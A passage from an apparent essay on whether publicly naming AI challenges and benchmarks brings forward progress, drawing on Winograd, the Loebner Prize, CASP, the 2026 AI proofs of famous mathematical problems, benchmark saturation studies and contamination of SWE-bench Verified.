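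GPT-3 may also have seen some of the schemas in training, since they and their answers had been on the web for years. If nobody had proposed the challenge, GPT-3 could not have seen them and might have scored lower, in which case the true gain from naming the challenge would be larger than these scores suggest. But a difference of five questions in 273 could easily be luck. If the target is "about 90%" rather than exactly 90%, GPT-3 had practically reached it, and the gain shrinks to six months.

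Naming the test probably brought a 90% score forward by six months to two years, a small gain for a challenge that took nine years to meet. That gain came much more from the purpose-made data than from the prize.

The capability date probably moved even less. Once Facebook released RoBERTa in July 2019, a competent team could have commissioned a dataset like WinoGrande within months for about $22,000, whether or not Levesque had proposed the test. But without the challenge, the team would have needed some extra time to work out how to write good questions, and it would have had little reason to spend the money.

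### Datasets and a lesson about tests

The challenge also produced things its creators had not aimed for. Researchers translated the schemas into at least eight languages and adapted the format to test for gender bias. One such dataset contains 720 sentences about people in various jobs and tests whether a program is more likely to link "his" than "her" to a surgeon. Kocijan and colleagues thought this work was still relevant to large language models, which learn from text full of the same stereotypes.

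The creators also concluded that a test that is easy to score often fails to settle the question. They had not required the explanations that Ortiz and others suggested, because they had no clear way to score them. They later wrote that leaving out explanations may have hastened the challenge's defeat, but that if they had required them, they would probably have ended up writing about the difficulty of scoring.

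## Targets that were named decades before they were reached

The Winograd challenge took nine years to meet, but other famous targets have gone unmet for decades. The reasons for each delay show what was needed besides publicity.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1990 Hugh Loebner launched a yearly contest based on the Turing test. According to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize*, he offered a gold medal and $100,000 for a machine whose answers were indistinguishable from a person's. The contest also had prestige. Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* lists on its committee the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Willard Van Orman Quine, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

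No program of the time could hold an open conversation, so the organisers restricted the test. In 1992 each terminal had one subject, such as pets or cooking, and referees walked around to make sure judges kept to it. Several judges still mistook a program for a person, as Education Week's *Ed-Tech Policy* (1993) reported. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) names Joseph Weintraub, the president of a software company, as the winner of the first contest in November 1991. His subject was "whimsical conversation", so his program's irrelevant answers could pass for jokes.

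Nobody came close to the gold medal, so entrants competed for the yearly bronze. Bhargava explains in *The Loebner Prize* that the bronze went to whichever entry seemed most human, however poor it was. In 2011 first place paid $4,000. An entrant could improve a chatbot's chances by writing more replies to questions that judges often asked and having it change the subject when it had no reply. This was a sensible way to beat the other chatbots, but it did not lead towards the gold because nobody can write enough replies to cover everything a person might say.

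Steve Worswick's Mitsuku, a chatbot that relied on hand-written rules, won the Loebner Prize for the fifth time in September 2019, according to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019). The organisers used no panel of judges that year and never held the contest again. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted by text for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

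The models that managed this needed text on the scale of the web, very many fast processors and a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A $4,000 prize could not have paid for any of these, and even $100,000 would have covered only a tiny part of the cost. Shieber had argued after the first contest that such a competition was inappropriate for the technology of the day.

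### Football by 2050

RoboCup held its first robot football tournament in 1997. Its organisers want a team of autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup holders under the official rules by 2050. That deadline is still 24 years away, so the target has not yet been missed.

As of 2026, the fastest robot sprinter from the Beijing games could outrun any footballer. But a robot footballer would also have to brake, turn, kick and get up after falls for 90 minutes, without injuring anyone in a tackle. RoboCup's humanoids still play other robots, in small teams on small pitches.

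RoboCup has avoided the Loebner Prize's main weakness by setting intermediate targets. It runs separate leagues for simulated players, wheeled robots and humanoids, and the organisers make the rules harder as teams improve. It has also had useful results outside football. Raffaello D'Andrea, who led Cornell University's winning teams, co-founded Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought in 2012. But a yearly tournament of university teams could not by itself produce cheap, powerful motors. Companies such as Unitree developed much of the hardware for fast humanoids because they wanted to sell robots.

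### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have measured but not yet published. Contestants receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measured shapes. The main score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

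Scores improved in the early contests as teams learned to copy the shapes of related proteins and to build new shapes from short fragments of known structures. Progress then nearly stopped on the hardest proteins, which had no known relatives to copy. From 2006 to 2016, the best team's typical score on them was around 40 or lower. AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, scored just under 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020.

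The contest was equally well known when progress was flat and when it sped up, so its publicity cannot explain the change. A better explanation is that researchers learned to use evidence from evolution. When two parts of a protein chain touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other. Researchers can work out which parts touch by comparing thousands of related sequences, but they could do this well only after genome sequencing became cheap and statistical methods improved. The best teams' accuracy at predicting these contacts rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, before DeepMind entered, and to 70% in 2018. For its 2020 system, DeepMind also used a newer kind of neural network and trained it on about 170,000 measured structures from a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971.

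Once DeepMind had a method, CASP let it test that method fairly against a quarter-century of other people's attempts. Biologists believed the result at once because nobody could have seen the answers beforehand. The contest may also have attracted DeepMind to the problem, since its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that he looks for problems with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. If so, CASP probably brought the solution forward, but by less than the ten years in which scores barely moved, because the necessary sequences and neural networks were not ready then.

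### Lists of open problems

Mathematicians were naming targets long before AI researchers were. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 problems for the coming century. Max Dehn solved the third that year, but the tenth wasn't solved until 1970. The eighth included the Riemann hypothesis, which was already 41 years old. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the hypothesis on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. Before 2026 only one of the seven had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, by Grigori Perelman, who turned down the money.

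Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette tried to measure how fast mathematicians settle well-known conjectures. Their data were consistent with a steady rate of about 1% a year, or an average wait of a century, although they warned that the records were too incomplete for firm conclusions. The problems that Paul Erdős posed fit this rate well. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists around 1,000 of them on a website, and The Decoder reports that people had solved about 380, or 38%, by September 2025. Erdős posed his problems between the 1930s and the 1990s, and at 1% a year mathematicians would settle 39% of a list in fifty years.

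These figures show that a problem's fame did not guarantee a quick solution. Judging whether listing a problem helped would require a matching list of unnamed problems.

The rate of solutions rose abruptly when AI models became good at mathematics. Roughly 50 more Erdős problems were solved in early 2026, some by people, some by AI and some by both. That is about 8% of the open problems in a few months, compared with about six solutions a year at the old rate. Some of the 50 were probably easy problems that hardly anyone had tried. The website did help with those, because it gave people a list of questions to put to a model.

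### The proofs of 2026

Harder problems followed. The table lists some of the main results and how the AI systems came to work on them.

| Date in 2026 | Result | How the problem was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | OpenAI was testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems |
| August | New bound related to the Riemann hypothesis | An Anthropic employee had asked for a proof of the hypothesis itself |
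| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem |
| 6 October | Papers on 372 open problems | OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems |
| 26 October | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture; refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Both were central to their fields, but neither was a Millennium problem |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician at Anthropic had wanted to prove it since his youth |

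The Riemann hypothesis shows most clearly that fame does little to get a problem solved while the necessary methods are missing. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. In August Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had told an unreleased version of its Claude model to "take a real stab" at a proof. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. On a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis either, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

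Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a full proof that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. The hypothesis was as famous in August as in November, but the later attempt had an expert in charge and probably a better model. We can't tell from these two attempts which of those differences mattered more.

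Fame may have delayed the proof. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* reports that experts had not worked on the problem because they thought it was so far out of reach. Claude's early responses to Sumner were also sceptical, and Sumner's main contribution was to send messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks the scepticism may come from training on text about how hard open problems are.

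Naming a conjecture can also send people in the wrong direction. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if you place *n* points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. Marcus reports in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* that, according to Bloom, most people who worked on the problem shared Erdős's belief and tried to prove it. OpenAI's model looked for a counterexample and found one.

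The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from the late 1990s, was similarly persuasive. It concerns the task of finding out whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and the hypothesis was that the worst-case running time of even the best method must also grow exponentially. Computer scientists widely believed this and based hundreds of papers on it, so they had little reason to look for a faster method. According to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026), OpenAI's model found one on 16 October, and a machine-checkable version existed a day later.

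In 1991, Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, a technical problem about how waves even out when averaged over time. Few outsiders had heard of it, but its proof also settled the famous Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture grew out of a 1917 puzzle about the smallest area needed to turn a needle around.

### Did the laboratories choose famous problems?

The Millennium Prize challenge plainly sped up progress on Navier–Stokes. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, and asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can ever reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that on 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had started training a new model only four days earlier. They immediately set it to work on all the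 open Millennium problems and a few other important ones, asking for both proofs and disproofs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the decision in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026): "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The researchers also gave the model some easier problems. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, solved one about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. This made Navier–Stokes look the most promising of the big problems, so OpenAI moved agents to it from the others. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 found that a fluid's speed can become infinite.

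Fame therefore put Navier–Stokes on the short list, and success on a related problem moved it to the top. The new model and the rumour determined the timing, since the Clay list had already been public for 26 years. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. News of successful inventions seems to have had a similar effect after the Crystal Palace exhibition, drawing other inventors into the same fields.

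Navier–Stokes was also already close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. People working with AI might have solved it within months or a few years even if OpenAI had ignored the list.

The prize money seems to have had almost no influence. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to solve a $1 million problem and does not intend to claim the prize. Alpöge was interested in the Riemann hypothesis long before he worked in AI. Soon after he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a television interviewer that he dreamed of solving it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Anthropic went public the day before he announced the proof, but he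 rejected what he called the "obvious cynical view" of the timing, TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports.

Other results depended less on a problem's fame. OpenAI had not specifically aimed its model at the unit-distance problem. The October papers came from a much broader test, in which the model received 4,000 open problems, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*. It produced results on about 9% of them. Few people outside the relevant specialities would have heard of most of the 4,000, but somebody had to write each one down as an open problem before it could be included.

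Many mathematicians object to this use of their problems. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, criticised "the push by AI companies to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark" (Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding. AGMAI, an advisory group set up by OpenAI, asked laboratories in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The computer scientist Cal Newport suggested to Marcus that the unit-distance result might have more to do with marketing a model than with advancing mathematics.

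Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections would become less convincing over time, because ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. He may be right, but this doesn't answer the charge that companies use famous problems as benchmarks. OpenAI supports that charge in its own account, where it describes the September effort as a way to evaluate the model.

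### What fame was worth

Once people have the means to solve a group of problems, fame influences which ones they try first. The time this saves depends on how long the other problems wait. OpenAI started on the Millennium problems at the start of September and had published results from its batch of 4,000 problems by 6 October. If Navier–Stokes had been just another problem in that batch, the model would have tried it about a month later at most. A robotics team that needs weeks for each chore takes much longer to work through its list, so naming a chore can get it attempted far sooner.

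Fame also brought more computing. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that models write, across all the problems in the September effort, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI would hardly have used that much computing on an obscure question. Fame could save years on a problem that needs such a large effort, because the problem would otherwise have to wait until the same work became cheap.

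Models could sometimes have solved the easier problems earlier than they did. In August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced ten major results, including a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which settled an old question in algebra. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two other models, Sol and Fable, then proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. He calls this an overhang of proofs that models could already have found if someone had asked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who repeats a result knows that an answer exists and which way it goes, and that knowledge alone can save a great deal of searching.

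Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that nobody could have chosen the Riemann hypothesis for being easy, because people had been naming it as a test of dangerously advanced AI for three decades before it was proved (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). After the earlier proofs, he says, one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

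OpenAI could show how much fame mattered by publishing its list of 4,000 problems, with the order in which the model tried them and the computing it spent on each. Researchers could then compare famous problems with obscure ones of similar difficulty. If the famous ones were solved sooner only because the model tried them first or spent more computing on them, fame would account for the difference. AGMAI has recommended that companies publish how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

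## Why named targets would look quick even if naming did nothing

Comparing famous problems with obscure ones is fair only if both groups were equally hard at the start. That is rarely true of AI benchmarks, because the people who write them look for tasks that machines can nearly do.

### Just out of reach

Designers aim for tests of intermediate difficulty, because a test that every system passes can't rank them and a test on which no system makes headway attracts few entrants. *SuperGLUE* (2019) describes how designers chose the language tasks for a successor to GLUE. They wanted tasks that were beyond the best existing systems but that most college-educated English speakers could do. They asked language researchers for ideas and received about 30. They tried out candidates on people and on a system based on BERT, then dropped those that people needed long training for or that the system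 already did well.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports that models scored above the human level on SuperGLUE within eighteen months. That speed is less surprising given that the designers had deliberately chosen tasks that educated readers did better than BERT, and that language models were improving quickly at the time. Holson's chores had a similar bias, because he expected robots to manage them fairly soon.

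Some designers now recommend much harder tests. Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, preferred benchmarks on which the best systems do very badly, because such benchmarks focus research on what is missing. One example was SWE-bench, which tests whether systems can fix real software faults. The top system then scored 12.5%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and calls a benchmark dead if the best model scores 80% on launch day. It also repeats advice from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models three times better would still score zero.

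Following Press's advice would weaken the selection effect, because a quick success on such a test would surprise even its designer. A starting score of 5% is less reassuring, because a model with that score can already do the task occasionally, and developers are often good at making occasional success regular.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose there are 100 problems that machines can't yet solve. Twenty of them will be solved within two years whatever anyone does, and the other 80 won't. A magazine names ten of the 100 as challenges. Its editors know the field well, so eight of their ten come from the twenty that will soon be solved.

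| How close the task was | Named | Named and done in two years | Not named | Not named and done in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to fall | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Far off | 2 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| All tasks | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 12 (13%) |

Named tasks look six times as likely to be solved, although naming did nothing. The difference disappears if you compare tasks that were equally close to being solved at the start, because every task in the first row was solved and no task in the second row was. Nobody can sort real tasks into those rows in advance, so the best substitute is a careful record of what the leading systems could do on the day the target was announced.

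The editors don't have to be especially good judges. If only five of their ten tasks were about to be solved, the two percentages would be 50% and 17%, and named tasks would still look three times as likely to be solved. Poor records also exaggerate the difference. If nobody demonstrates half of the 12 unnamed successes, an outsider will count only six out of 90, or 7%.

A real effect of naming would be hard to detect against this background. If naming caused one of the two distant tasks to be solved, nine of the ten named tasks would be solved instead of eight, and the gap between named and unnamed tasks would widen from 67 percentage points to 77. Crediting naming with the whole gap would overstate its effect more than sevenfold. The agricultural society's three-year rotation was useful to economists because it took most of the choice of targets away from the organisers.

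### Keeping the questions that a model gets wrong

Designers also select individual questions, often by running a strong model on a large pool, throwing out the questions it answers correctly and publishing the rest. shash42 points out in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that scores on such a test can rise faster than the models improve.

In the post's example, a model gets 70% of the question pool right, and the designer keeps the 30% it got wrong. The model scores 0% when the benchmark launches, and people share that score as proof that language models can't do the task. But if the model's mistakes were random, a different model of the same ability would get 70% of the published questions right.

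Mistakes aren't pure chance, as shash42 grants, because some questions really are harder. But scores can still rebound if mistakes are partly chance. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, current models always get 60 right, always get 20 wrong, and have an even chance on each of the other 20. One model will miss about 30 questions, made up of the 20 that models always get wrong and about ten of the even-chance ones. If the designer publishes those 30, an equally good rival will get about five of those ten right and score about 17%. The original model would do about as well on a second try.

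Early gains on a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that it prompted any new work. ProgramBench tests whether models can write whole programs. In an interview with its creator, John Yang, Snorkel AI noted that every leading model scored 0% at launch and that a GPT model scored above zero about a week later. A week is hardly long enough for a company to train and release a model in response, so the ability probably already existed or was in development when the benchmark came out.

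### Targets that have lasted

Old targets have the opposite bias. If people still cite a target after many years, many attempts to reach it have usually failed, which is evidence that it is hard.

Suppose that researchers name 100 tasks. Half are easy, with a 50% chance of being solved in any year, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. About 27 will be solved in the first year. After five years, only one or two of the easy tasks will be left, along with about 39 of the hard ones, and the remaining tasks will have, on average, less than a 7% chance of being solved in the next year. The average drops because most of the easy tasks have been solved, not because any task has become harder.

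There are signs of this in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), which examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to test their models. On 27 of them, at least one model had reached 80%. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Only two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, were older, and both test video understanding.

In Deveci and Ataman's data, ten of the 25 unsolved benchmarks came out before 2025, so at least 27% of the benchmarks from before 2025 were still unsolved. These figures don't support their conclusion that models had passed nearly all of those older benchmarks.

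An unsolved benchmark's age is evidence that it is hard only if people have been trying to solve it, and an earlier survey suggests that often they haven't. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only about half had results from three or more different dates. Many of the rest may have gone unsolved because nobody cared about them.

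Attention was also very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Publishing a benchmark usually doesn't make it famous, and people who argue that benchmarks drive progress tend to cite the few that became famous, such as ImageNet. Some of those may have become famous because models were already starting to do well on them.

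Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 score histories by shape. The best score rose steadily in 460 of them and levelled off early in 378. In the other 241, it stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped, as it did in the protein-folding contest. A long record of failure shows that a target is hard for the methods people have tried, but it is much weaker evidence that the target will be hard for a new method.

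Benchmarks that models master quickly tend to fall out of use. Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE because scores had risen too fast to leave room for big gains. Deveci and Ataman noticed that the three companies also tended to drop a benchmark once their models did well on it. A list of benchmarks in current use therefore over-represents the ones that models master slowly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was on such lists for years. Epoch AI writes in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that it lasted remarkably long but was clearly saturated by May 2026.

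### How to measure saturation

Akhtar and colleagues, who found 29 of 60 language benchmarks saturated, studied which kinds of benchmark last. They chose the benchmarks mainly from 61 documents in which large AI developers had reported test results between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents mentioned 190 benchmarks, and a benchmark normally had to appear in at least five of them to qualify. The team then added some benchmarks from widely cited papers and some of scarce types, such as multilingual ones.

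For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues took the five best models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the uncertainty in the scores. Write *s*₁ for the best score and *s*₅ for the fifth best, both as fractions of 1, and *n* for the number of questions. The uncertainty in the gap is its standard error:

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

The saturation index *S* then follows from the size of the gap relative to that error:

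*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is near 1 when the top models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are well spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is at most about 0.6 standard errors.

For example, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%, a gap of 0.01. The standard error is 0.034, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The table gives the published values for five benchmarks.

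| Benchmark | What it tests | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed questions, regularly replaced | 1.1 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 1.0 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 3.9 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 6.7 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 11.4 | 0.22 | Low |

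The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. An ordinary standard error would divide by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. With the ordinary version, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which would put it in the low category. Across the study, only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category after this change. Their order changes much less, so the study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

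The formula also partly builds in one of the main findings, that longer tests are less saturated. If two tests have identical scores, the formula gives the one with more questions a lower index.

### Age and popularity

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had high or very high saturation, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend with age was not statistically significant, but when the team analysed all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the two most consistent factors.

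Heavily cited benchmarks also had higher indexes, but older benchmarks have had more time to collect citations. After controlling for age, the team found that saturation had a correlation of 0.22 with citations, which was not statistically significant, and only 0.05 with the number of company reports that used a benchmark.

Nearly all 60 benchmarks were already in wide use, so the study compares famous benchmarks with slightly more famous ones and could miss an effect of fame. The sample is also small. With about 60 benchmarks, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one anywhere from zero to roughly 0.45.

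A bigger difficulty is that the index measures how close together the top scores are, not how long models took to reach a given score. A benchmark that models mastered in five months and one that took them five years will have the same index if the top five scores are equally close today. The top scores can also be close together when models are still well short of success. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues also require scores to be near the benchmark's ceiling, but they treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model always meets that condition.

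A benchmark can also be classed as unsaturated after a model has reached its target. The study lists ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, yet OpenAI's o3 preview had passed the prize's 85% mark on the first version of those puzzles in December 2024. A forecaster could not have used the index to work out when a model would reach 85%.

Benchmarks seemed to last longer when experts wrote the questions. This fits the selection explanation, because experts can write questions that are further beyond current models. The difference may also be an effect of age, since crowdsourced benchmarks, built from the work of many online contributors, were older on average.

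### Secret questions and public targets

The study's four benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as the public ones, but four is too few to establish much. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true rate of saturation among such benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

Benchmark organisers have good reason to keep questions secret. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones. They want organisers to hide a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) and publish its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so), as the College Board does with the SAT, the American university entrance test.

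That arrangement makes cheating harder, but the target remains public. In its face recognition tests, for example, NIST publishes the results but keeps the images secret, often even after a test is over. A company that wants to do well can still hire specialists and collect its own face images. Measuring the effect of naming would require a benchmark whose existence is secret, and none of the 60 met that condition.

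Such secrecy is hard to maintain. People can usually test a commercial model only by sending it the questions over the internet, so the company that runs the model could record them. Truong and colleagues consider this a greater threat than leaks from a human exam, because people forget most of the questions.

### Should safety researchers publish capability tests?

Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI build benchmarks to show how capable it is becoming. Others in the same community fear that this speeds it up. In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was about to fund work on measuring what language models could do in the real world. Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*, asked 47 experienced people in the field whether that would do more good than harm. (An RFP is a request for proposals.)

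Thirty replied. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 out of 47 would still be a narrow majority. But the invitation said that Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner and thought the benefits outweighed this, which may have influenced some answers. The survey also measured only opinions, and nobody had good data on how much such benchmarks speed up AI.

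Two people explained the doubts in published replies. Nate Soares had no idea whether the project was good. He feared that tests would give people a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to a bad result. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but thought the answer depended on what the money paid for. He was comfortable with small fine-tuning runs costing under $1 million, but opposed something like a $5 million run that trained models on many game environments.

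The argument continued in 2026. Nick Laing, replying to Guthmann (2026) in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, guessed that benchmarks do slightly more harm than good. He thought they give companies a clear target to race towards, help them measure progress and encourage investment. Michael Dickens added that people with real power tend to ignore alarming results, so the benefits are small.

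Supporters reply that any law or company policy that restricts AI above a certain level needs a way to measure that level. In the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, one commenter suggested another possible reason: AI companies already have internal tests, so a public benchmark mainly helps everyone else see how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) likewise presents benchmarks as a way to learn about AI's likely economic impact. But another participant in the discussion said that a test designed to convince sceptics can also convince investors.

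A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model* pointed out that much of this depends on what people would try anyway. Publishing a benchmark does little harm if companies would soon have built or tested something without it, but could do harm if they wouldn't have.

The supporters' argument is strongest for skills that companies can sell, such as programming, because companies already have good reason to measure and improve them. It is weaker for skills that no company was measuring, such as solving ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. The puzzles have no commercial use, and the leading laboratories probably wouldn't have reported scores on them if they had been obscure.

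What researchers publish also matters. In the Winograd case, purpose-made training questions did far more than the prize to speed up progress toward the target. A large set of tasks with an automatic scorer is therefore probably the riskiest thing to release, because developers can train on it directly. Publishing only the scores and a description of the test would give governments most of what they need. Developers would still know the target, but they would have to make their own practice material. The saturation study can't settle the dispute, since it includes no benchmarks that researchers built but kept private.

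### Publishing at random

Akhtar and colleagues call for causal studies that compare different patterns of exposure. SuperGLUE's designers received about 30 task proposals and used only some of them. An easy first step would be to test later models on the rejected tasks, if anyone has kept them. Comparing these with the chosen tasks would be fair only near the cut-off, because the designers rejected some tasks for being too easy or too hard.

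A randomised trial would be much better. The organisers would write pairs of benchmarks, matched on how well today's best models do, how long a person needs, and how much the skill is worth commercially. For each pair, they would toss a coin to decide which benchmark to publish, and tell nobody about the other. They would run each new model on both benchmarks on the day it came out, and record when a model first reached, say, 80% on each. If naming does nothing, models should reach that score on the published benchmark first in about half of the pairs.

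Because the organisers would test every model on both benchmarks, results on the secret one wouldn't be delayed until somebody took an interest in it. The trial would therefore measure *C*₀ − *C*₁, the effect of naming on the capability date, with the waiting time largely removed. The organisers would need to score models on unreleased questions from the published benchmarks, or a model could reach 80% by memorising the public ones. They would also have to run the models on their own computers, or get the companies to agree not to record the questions.

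The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that naming a benchmark leads researchers to reach its target six months sooner on average, and that the difference within a pair typically varies by a year either way. The organisers would need a little over 30 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, or about 125 if the effect were three months. Writing that many benchmarks for the trial would be expensive, but researchers already publish many, and some might agree to let a coin toss decide whether their finished benchmark came out now or in two years.

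Spillovers would be harder to handle. If a company collects data for a published test of legal reasoning, its model may also improve at the secret test of tax advice, and the trial will understate the effect of naming. Choosing less similar pairs would reduce this problem but make the comparison noisier. Most of the published benchmarks would probably also attract little attention, as most did in the survey by Ott and colleagues. The organisers could therefore hold a second lottery among the published benchmarks and give the winners a cash prize and a publicity campaign, to measure how much fame adds to the effect of publication alone.

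## When the score rises faster than the ability

Even a perfectly run trial would show only how soon models reach 80% on a benchmark. A model that scores 80% on a programming test may still program poorly, because developers can raise a score in ways that add little to the model's ability. The model may have trained on the test questions or on very similar ones. Its developers may have fixed only the most widely quoted mistakes, or published only its best results.

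### Answers in the training data

Contamination usually starts with a web page that contains test questions. Developers search their training data for copies and delete them, but a search for matching text misses reworded questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also describes less obvious routes. Developers may train on a dataset derived from the benchmark, or on other material from the same source as the test questions. They can also submit many versions of a model to the same secret test, which gradually fits the model to that test even if they never see a question.

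The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified is an unusually well-documented case. The original SWE-bench uses real faults from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of the fault and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix, which is scored by running tests the model can't see. Some of the original tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the Verified version.

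Companies soon quoted the score whenever they released a model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives unfair tests and contamination as the reasons.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed the rest. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One hidden test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

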